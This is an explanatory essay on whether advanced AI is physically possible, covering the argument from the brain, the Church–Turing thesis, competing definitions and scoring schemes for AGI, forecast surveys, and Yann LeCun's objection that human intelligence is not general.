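# Whether advanced AI is physically possible: the argument from the brain, and what counts as advanced AI

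## What the question asks

Advanced AI is an artificial system that can do all or nearly all the cognitive tasks humans can, at least as well as humans do. A cognitive task is one that is difficult because of the perceiving, remembering, reasoning, planning or communicating it requires, such as translating a contract, unlike carrying a piano upstairs. Such a system is most often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though authors define the term differently. Since at least the mid-twentieth century, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether people could make one. The best-known reason for thinking they could is that the human brain is a physical object and already does everything such a system would have to do.

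Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether advanced AI is possible, without either being mistaken, because they use "possible" in different senses. Suppose both believe that the brain is wholly physical, that a large enough computer could in principle track every atom in it, that nobody will ever have a computer that large, and that no method that needs less computing power would work. One concludes that advanced AI is possible because no law of nature rules it out, while the other concludes that it is impossible because nobody could ever have it.

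In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, though they are strict materialists. They claim that nobody can obtain the right equations for the brain's behaviour or its starting state, not that the behaviour would be uncomputable for someone who knew both. Many people who think advanced AI is possible could accept this about an exact model of a brain, and would then ask whether a machine needs one.

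### Four senses of "possible"

People use "possible" to make at least four different claims about advanced AI: that it is conceivable, that the laws of nature permit it, that a computer could run it with feasible resources, and that people will build it.

Something is conceivable if its description contains no contradiction. A wheel that grinds corn forever without fuel, wind or water is conceivable. Inventors drew such wheels for centuries, but the conservation of energy rules them all out. Similarly, a robot in a novel shows that advanced AI is conceivable, but is not evidence that it is physically possible.

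Something is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it, whether or not anyone knows how to bring it about. This definition sets no limit on the time or resources required. A thief can open any combination lock by trying every combination. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, which a thief could try in a long afternoon. With forty dials, trying a billion combinations every second would take far longer than the universe has existed. Computer scientists likewise call a problem computable if a step-by-step procedure would solve it given enough time and memory, and tractable if the time and memory needed do not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

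Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, applied this to the brain after reading the philosopher and AI critic Hubert Dreyfus. An atom-by-atom simulation would have to cover trillions of cells with trillions of atoms in each, which Topper judged far beyond any realistic amount of computing power. A practical program would have to produce intelligent behaviour with much less computation, and Topper worried that this might not be possible. A computer has to calculate which shape has the least surface area, but a soap bubble takes that shape without calculating anything, and perhaps the brain produces intelligent behaviour in a similar way. Topper eventually rejected this comparison because it was unclear what getting a result "for free" would mean. Even so, the fact that a physical object does something easily does not by itself show that a digital computer could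 do it with little computation.

A computer is only one kind of artefact, so the conclusion about advanced AI has a weak and a strong form. The weak conclusion is that some artefact, of whatever material, could match human cognitive abilities. The strong conclusion is that a digital computer running a suitable program could. Someone who pictures neural tissue grown in a laboratory to an engineer's design might accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one. A system can also be physically possible but impractical to run. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) concludes that running a system well beyond human ability on present-day chips would take more energy than civilisation can supply, but that such a system is not impossible in principle.

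Something can be feasible and still go unbuilt. Concorde flew paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and for the next twenty years no airline sold a supersonic ticket, although engineers plainly knew how to make the aircraft. Whether people will build advanced AI depends on money, law and choice as well as on physics. A working machine would settle whether advanced AI is physically possible, but even a confident forecast that people will build one would not.

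### The brain in numbers

*Consciousness and Energy Processing in Neural Systems* describes how neurons, the brain's signalling cells, fire. A resting neuron has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its outer membrane. Signals from neighbouring cells shift that voltage, and if it reaches a threshold, the neuron sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end, the pulse acts on other neurons through junctions called synapses.

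The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, which is a reasonable estimate with a wide margin of error. The figure comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, rechecked the statistics and found that four brains show only that the average for men is between about 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average between about 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

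The brain has far more synapses than neurons. The review *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives a figure of about 100 trillion (10^14) spines, the tiny outgrowths on which many synapses sit, for the cerebral cortex alone. That number is therefore a reasonable minimum for synapses in the whole brain. A single large cortical neuron can form about 30,000 synapses.

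Neurons fire slowly compared with computer chips. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* cites average rates of roughly 1.5 to 4 firings a second, while a chip goes through billions of cycles in the same time. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, notes that the whole brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. These figures matter a good deal for estimating how large a computer would be needed to match human abilities, but they don't affect whether physics permits such a machine.

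### What it means to process information

People who find the case for advanced AI obvious often add that the brain is an information processor. This can mean very little, depending on what "information" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* lists several senses. In the thermodynamic sense, any difference between two distinguishable states counts as information, so a boiling kettle processes information too. In a more useful sense, a signal carries information when it reliably correlates with its source, as the firing of certain neurons behind the eye correlates with light. Saying that a system computes is a further claim. On one leading account, it means that the system transforms signals by a rule that depends on differences between parts of the signal and not on what the signal is made of, which is why gears, relays and transistors can all do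 the same sum.

A physical system isn't a computer just because a program can model it. A program can model a river, for example, but the river isn't a computer. Philosophers have had trouble saying exactly why not. If a rock warms one degree at a time in the morning sun, and we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock appears to be running a very small program. The common reply is that a real computer would also go through the right steps under other conditions, whereas the rock's sequence would break if a cloud blocked the sun.

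Whether the brain computes in a sense that excludes rocks is still disputed. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, takes the idea literally but wants empirical criteria for it, since otherwise the description is a matter of perspective. The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, objects that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow and too entangled with the rest of the body to reduce to yes-or-no logic. Her point about yes-or-no logic is weaker than it sounds, because analog computers work with continuous quantities and digital ones routinely approximate them. The possibility of advanced AI does not depend on who is right. Weather models forecast rain although the atmosphere is probably not a computer, and a machine might similarly match a person's answers even if the person's brain does not compute them.

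### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

A Turing machine is an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 to define exactly what it means to follow a procedure. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's current state determine what the head writes, which way it moves, and which state comes next. For example, a machine needs only a few rules to add one to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left, and if it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it produces 1100 (twelve).

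Turing showed that a single Turing machine, called universal, can imitate any other if its tape begins with a description of that machine. Modern computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite. They still cannot compute every function. All possible programs fit in a numbered list, but no numbered list can include every function on the whole numbers, so most of these functions have no program. For example, no program can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop.

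The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any effective method. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, ends after finitely many steps, and can be followed by a person with only paper, pencil and patience. The evidence for the thesis is very good. Several logicians tried to define such methods in quite different ways, and all their definitions covered the same functions.

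The Church-Turing thesis is about what a clerk can do by rote, and it implies nothing about storms or brains. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Jack Copeland complains that John Searle and Paul and Patricia Churchland, among other philosophers, missed this when they cited Church or Turing to support the claim that a computer could simulate the brain. Copeland considers it an open question whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute. The thesis also puts no limit on how long the clerk may take. A clerk can test whether a logical formula is true under all circumstances by writing out a table of every combination of true and false for its component statements. This counts as an effective method even though the table for 300 statements would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

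People who invoke the Church-Turing thesis usually want a claim about physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed one in 1985, that a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Researchers do rely on physical versions of the thesis. For example, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses one to connect computer science with physics. Randomness is a problem for the strongest versions. Suppose a device records 1 for each second in which some atom in a radioactive sample decays and 0 for each second in which none does. If it continued forever, the resulting sequence would almost certainly be one that no Turing machine could produce. This matters little for the prospects of AI, because nobody can use such a sequence to answer a chosen question, and an engineer who wanted real randomness could put a radioactive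 sample inside the machine.

A more modest version covers only devices that people can set, read and run again. Under this version, a Turing machine can compute any function that such a device computes. Every computer so far fits this description, but that does not show that the brain does. For AI, it matters more whether a program can approximate a physical process closely enough for the purpose at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on physical computation points out that the answer depends on the process, what scientists know about it and how much computing power they have.

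### The argument and the replies to it

The argument from the brain is that the human brain is a physical system that performs the full range of human cognitive tasks, so the laws of nature permit such systems. Nothing in those laws limits this ability to systems that grow, as opposed to ones people make, so advanced AI is physically possible. This argument supports at most the weak conclusion, because the strong one needs a further premise about brains and computation.

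Some critics hold that human thought includes steps no program could carry out, which would refute the strong conclusion but not the weak one. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is physical but deny that anyone can model it well enough to match what it does. Simon (2024) argues against them in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that human intelligence is computational and that emulating a whole brain on a computer may be possible. Others doubt that human ability is a sensible standard of generality. Some would deny that a machine thinks even if it passed every test. The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted at length in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects that behavioural tests cannot distinguish intelligence from a clever simulation of it.

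Feser's objection does not bear on whether advanced AI is possible, because advanced AI is defined by ability. Whether a machine with all human abilities would also be conscious, meaning that it would have experiences of its own, is a separate question, and people answer the two in different combinations. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, but grants that present AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, maintains that AI will never be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Most participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that machines with subjective experience are possible in principle, but that result does not measure their views on what machines could do.

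The two questions would be connected if intelligence above a certain level brought consciousness with it by default, a possibility discussed in that survey. A proof that machines cannot be conscious would then also limit how intelligent they could be. The questions would also be connected if some cognitive task were impossible without consciousness. Olkowski bases much of her case on where in the brain consciousness arises, so that part of it bears on advanced AI only if such a task exists.

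## Defining advanced AI by the tasks it can do

Most definitions of AGI specify a range of tasks and a level of performance, but not how the system works or whether it has experiences. This approach follows Alan Turing, who in 1950 thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to answer and replaced it with a test of whether a person in a typed conversation could tell a machine from a human. Hardly anyone still treats that test as a measure of general ability, because people are easy to fool, but researchers still judge machines by what they do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions, finds that most concern what a system can accomplish, and makes this focus the first of its six principles for a good definition.

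An AI's abilities are much easier to check than its mechanism. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, and there is still no agreed way to find out whether a given computer is one. A bilingual lawyer can check in an afternoon whether it can translate a contract. A definition based on ability also includes machines that get human results by methods no brain uses.

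### The main definitions since 1997

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence", in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) reprints his definition, which covers systems that rival or surpass the brain "in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. The comparison with the brain's complexity is partly about how a system works, but Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious or modelled on the brain. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same sentence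 without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition look wider than it was.

Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same name in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two of them popularized it, using it to mean a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, has said in interviews that such a machine could do "pretty much any cognitive task" that humans can.

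Other definitions are based on paid work. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". This became known as the employment test. Nilsson wanted systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as people do, rather than a separate program for each job. OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This bar is higher than Nilsson's in one respect, because the systems have to outperform people and not just replace them. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had also signed an agreement under which AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

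Profit is a poor measure of ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Definitions based on the value of work are more sensible, but they have a related weakness if they require that the work gets done. If a country barred AI systems from practising medicine, the law would make AGI more distant under a definition that counts jobs replaced, without changing what the systems can do. Morris and colleagues therefore want a definition to depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. They also note that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more broadly that economic value is a contentious goal for AI research.

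A minority of researchers define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns or how well it performs across all possible environments, rather than by a list of human tasks.

### Which tasks, whose performance, under what conditions

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. How these are specified largely determines whether a given system qualifies.

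Definitions differ on whether advanced AI must be able to do physical work. Nilsson's covers plumbing and nursing as well as accountancy. OpenAI's also includes physical work if read literally, although Morris and colleagues infer from the company's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that it meant something narrower. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test of AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Most other definitions leave out physical work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives a good reason to do so: a system could threaten national security and still fail to qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. The three concluded that "AGI" was too vague to be very useful and that governments should watch for specific dangerous abilities instead,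 though Hendrycks was the lead author of a detailed definition of AGI seven months later.

Excluding physical tasks leaves an unclear boundary. Surgery takes a great deal of judgement as well as a steady hand, and it is hard to separate the two. A system might also need a body to learn some cognitive tasks well. Morris and colleagues allow for this, but they treat it as a matter of how to build AGI, not as part of its definition. They do require that a system be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help.

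The choice of which humans to compare AI with makes an even larger difference. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers asked only for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar asked for one that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Billions of ordinary brains show that physics permits the ability Chalmers describes, but no single brain has ever done what Suleyman and Bhaskar describe, since the best chess player is not also the best poet and the best tax lawyer. To cover their definition, a defender of the argument from the brain would have to add the plausible premise that if separate physical systems can each do one of these things, a larger physical system could do all of them.

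Definitions based on tasks often leave out reliability. Morris and colleagues say that a language model that can write code but is not reliably correct does not yet perform well enough, however many topics it covers. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of human expert work, before an AI system's success rate falls below a chosen figure. At 80% success, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Whether 80% is good enough depends on the job. A ten-step job with no opportunity to fix mistakes succeeds about 11% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and about 90% of the time if each step has a 99% chance.

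Several definitions of advanced AI include cost, which has no bearing on whether such a system is physically possible. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, requires AGI to cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. A system that met every other requirement but cost a thousand times as much as a person would not count as AGI until it became 200 times cheaper to run. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could keep falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the system would become AGI within four years without gaining any new abilities.

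Tools complicate the comparison because both people and AI systems use them. A test of historical knowledge does not measure a system's memory if the system can search the internet, but people look things up at work too. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the human volunteers the same tools as the machine. Even then, human performance changes over time, because people with better tools and education can do more. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building their own and having it do the task. Measuring human performance at a fixed date avoids the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025.

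### Performance against generality

Much confusion about AGI comes from taking "general" to mean "very good". Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) illustrates the difference by comparing pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs trained to predict text), which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything put to them in words.

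Morris and colleagues turned this into a grid. Its columns are for generality: a system is either narrow, with a clearly defined set of tasks, or general, with a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Its rows are for performance:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
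| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A compiler, which translates program code for a computer to run, is narrow at Level 0. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that farms out small jobs to people online, is general at Level 0 because humans do the work. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is narrow at Level 4. A general system gets the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models Level 1 overall.

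Other definitions of AGI can be placed on the grid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived because language models could handle so many topics and kinds of task, which corresponds to Level 1. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's charter at Level 4 and most others at Level 2. Two people may therefore agree about what every system can do but disagree about whether AGI exists, because they have different levels in mind. Musser reports that OpenAI described AGI as arrived or imminent when it released a model in September 2026, although by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier.

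The percentiles are harder to meet than they look because they apply only to adults who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Most adults cannot translate Japanese into French at all, but the median person among those who can is quite good. To reach Level 2 on most cognitive tasks, a system would have to match the typical translator, the typical lawyer and the typical radiologist at once, and no individual person comes near that. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single median human, but then equate it with Level 2, which is a much stronger requirement.

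The columns have also been criticized for making generality all-or-nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who propose five steps of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. Their criticism seems right, because a system that had mastered nearly every office job and one that had mastered slightly more than half would both count as "general" on the original grid, but the second would fall well short of advanced AI if that means doing all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

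### How the wording changes the forecasts

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047, as Aguilera Briones recounts, with a 10% chance by 2027. When they asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2116.

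These answers are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of a nurse or a judge, including the parts of the job that nobody writes down, while "task" made them think of something like a test question. Whatever the explanation, much of the gap came from the wording rather than from views about technology. Both dates are now mainly of historical interest because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

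The Forecasting Research Institute tried to define AGI more exactly in a survey it ran in April and May 2026. Its definition was a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. For superforecasters the date was 2047.

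These dates are conditional, and someone who held both median expert views would give only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' 2047 matches the 2023 figure for "every task" only by coincidence, because the 2026 definition leaves out physical work and lets machines cost more than people. A footnote to the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version has no cost limit but sets a higher standard of performance, since beating the best accountant is harder than beating one in the top tenth.

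Other forecasts use looser definitions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", and a reader of its blog objected that "virtually" was undefined. If the last few percent of tasks turn out to be much harder than the rest, the meaning of that word could shift the forecast by years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* warns that forecasters sometimes change their definitions between predictions, so a date can move even when the forecaster's view of the technology has not. The company FutureSearch compared forecasters under a shared definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans, but acknowledged that this definition did not fit some of them well.

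### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition of AGI that would yield a numerical score. They count a system as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they drew on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and finding out which scores tend to rise and fall together. They treated tests whose scores did so as measures of a single broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten of these abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

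| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each row's score is the sum of scores for narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (working out the rule behind a pattern), 2 for inferring what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adapting, for a total of 7.

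The 30 points that separate the models came mostly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in something new and still have it later. The tests use tasks that people find easy, such as recalling the name of someone met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models also got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, which the scheme counts under retrieval, a separate ability.

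Users can work around the memory problem by pasting a whole project into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality, since pasting in material becomes expensive and stops working for tasks that build up weeks of context. Their objection is reasonable for such long tasks, but a person with a bad memory and a good notebook can do many jobs. If advanced AI is defined by the tasks it can do, it should not matter much where the system keeps its notes.

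The scheme leaves out movement, touch and the specialised knowledge that makes someone valuable at work, so a system could score 100 points and still be unable to replace a tax accountant. The examples are in English. People grade the systems by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different graders could give different totals. As of August 2026, their project page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

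The theory would also miss any ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, however important, because its categories come from statistics on how people differ. Some of the abilities that are hardest for machines could be of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues partly cover this gap by adding questions about common sense, such as what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, but the theory gives no assurance that the list of abilities is complete.

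### What happens when one ability scores zero

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 with no long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that such a system is not general and that the scoring should reflect this.

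The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary (arithmetic) mean is their sum, 570, divided by ten, which is 57. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's single 0 makes the result 0. GPT-4, with four zeros, also gets 0.

Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, but this figure is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero score would make the mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny constant. A constant a thousand times smaller would cut the mean from 16 to 8.

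Because a flat zero is not very informative, Fourati prefers to combine many averages. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, the generalised mean is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values of *p* give the weakest score more influence. Fourati averages the result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 and GPT-4 a score of 7. These figures are based on a slightly earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores and no memory storage would get a little under 40, compared with 90 from simple addition.

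Fourati is right that a mean of 57 overstates how close GPT-5 was to doing nearly everything a person can. But the geometric mean also has a serious problem as a measurement, because it depends on how abilities are divided. If the scheme had combined storage and retrieval, both parts of long-term memory, into one ability worth 20 points, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 on it and had no zeros. Its geometric mean, with that ability counting double, would be about 49, while the ordinary mean would still be 57. Splitting abilities more finely has the opposite effect. When Fourati applies geometric means inside each ability, GPT-5's hearing score drops from 60 to nearly nothing, because it got no points for rhythm or musical judgement.

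Fourati also offers outside evidence for GPT-5's score of 24. Versions of GPT-5 got about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that tests reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, and these results are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are on different scales, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

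### A profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues give a system a separate result for each of ten faculties and do not propose a total, which avoids the problem of averaging. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones at once.

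The method has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. These tasks should be held out, meaning kept private so that the answers cannot appear in the system's training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile, which might show a system at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning.

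Burnell and colleagues propose a human sample that represents the population of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This is a much lower standard than that of the Levels grid, which compares systems with skilled adults, although several people worked on both. For example, a system could answer questions about contract law better than most adults but worse than almost any lawyer.

The two scoring schemes differ in how they treat tools. Burnell and colleagues would test a product as a whole, including any search engine or memory the developer has built in, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would say the same additions hide a missing ability. Testing the whole product seems the better way to judge whether a machine can do what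 people do, provided the tests include work that lasts for weeks. Testing without tools is better for finding out what a system still lacks.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends on hardware as well as thinking, and they recommend measuring it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give it a tenth of the marks. Burnell and colleagues also do not treat creativity as a separate faculty, because people disagree about how to judge it, and they exclude a system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. They do not regard the tests as a substitute for trying a system in the actual job. The largest gap is that in March 2026 they had no results to report. Their published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and good tests were still missing for much of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

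One of those hypothetical systems beats the human median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say that it would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but it would probably do better than that. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half. Since most people are below average in at least one faculty, a machine with the median score on everything would be more evenly capable than a typical person. Some people do have such a profile, though, and their brains show that physics allows it. There may be nobody alive who is at the 99th percentile on all ten, so this argument may not extend to a machine that scores that high.

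## Whether human ability is a standard of generality

The term "artificial general intelligence" implies that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his comments on a podcast in late 2025. He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he more mildly called AGI "kind of a misnomer".

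If LeCun is right that human intelligence is specialised, "artificial general intelligence" may simply be a poor name for AI that matches people. His view would matter more if human specialisation meant that no machine could match people, or that matching them was the wrong goal.

LeCun also co-wrote the fullest statement of the case, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). In it, he and his colleagues argue that people call humans general for two bad reasons. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as walk, plan and think abstractly. The other is that a person can train for almost any job. In both cases, they say, people define generality by what humans do and then find that humans have it. Evolution equipped humans for survival, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although computers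 mastered chess first. An ordinary chess program easily beats Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human player ever. LeCun says this is because people lack the memory to search through many possible lines of play.

The chess example shows that people are far from the best possible players, but they could still be general, because generality doesn't require being the best at everything. A family doctor is a generalist despite knowing less about hearts than a cardiologist.

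### Counting the tasks a brain cannot do

LeCun also made a mathematical argument in a post on X in December 2025. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Suppose each is either on or off, and the task is to answer yes or no to a question about the image, such as whether it contains a cat. The argument depends on how many different tasks of this kind there are.

With two fibres there are four possible images. A task assigns yes or no to each image, so there are 2^4 = 16 tasks. With three fibres there are eight images and 2^8 = 256 tasks. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 images, a number with 301,030 digits, and 2^(2^1,000,000) tasks.

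LeCun then supposes that a brain has 10^14 synapses and that 32 bits describe the state of each. That makes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so a brain has at most 2^(3.2×10^15) possible states and can represent at most that many tasks, a tiny fraction of the total. The argument also works with far fewer than a million fibres. A panel of 52 lights has about 4.5 × 10^15 possible patterns, which gives about 2^(4.5×10^15) yes-or-no tasks, more than the number of brain states in LeCun's estimate.

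The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to every finite machine. A machine that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe still could not represent every yes-or-no task with 266 inputs. The count therefore rules out any machine, biological or electronic, that can do every task. To match people, a machine needs to do only the tasks people can do. On LeCun's figures, 400 terabytes, or about twenty large hard drives, would be enough to record the state of any brain. Recording a state is much easier than finding the right one or running it, but the count gives no reason to think that machines cannot match human abilities.

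Nearly all the tasks in the count are also patternless, so the only way to state one is to list the answer for every image. It is hard to see why anyone would want to do such a task. LeCun offers a counterargument in an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's clip *Yann LeCun*. He says that we describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignore the positions of its molecules, but the molecules may be moving in highly structured ways that we are not wired to perceive. He may be right, and bats do perceive things by echo that people can't. But the count includes every task, structured or not, so we can't use it to estimate how many useful tasks people are unable to do.

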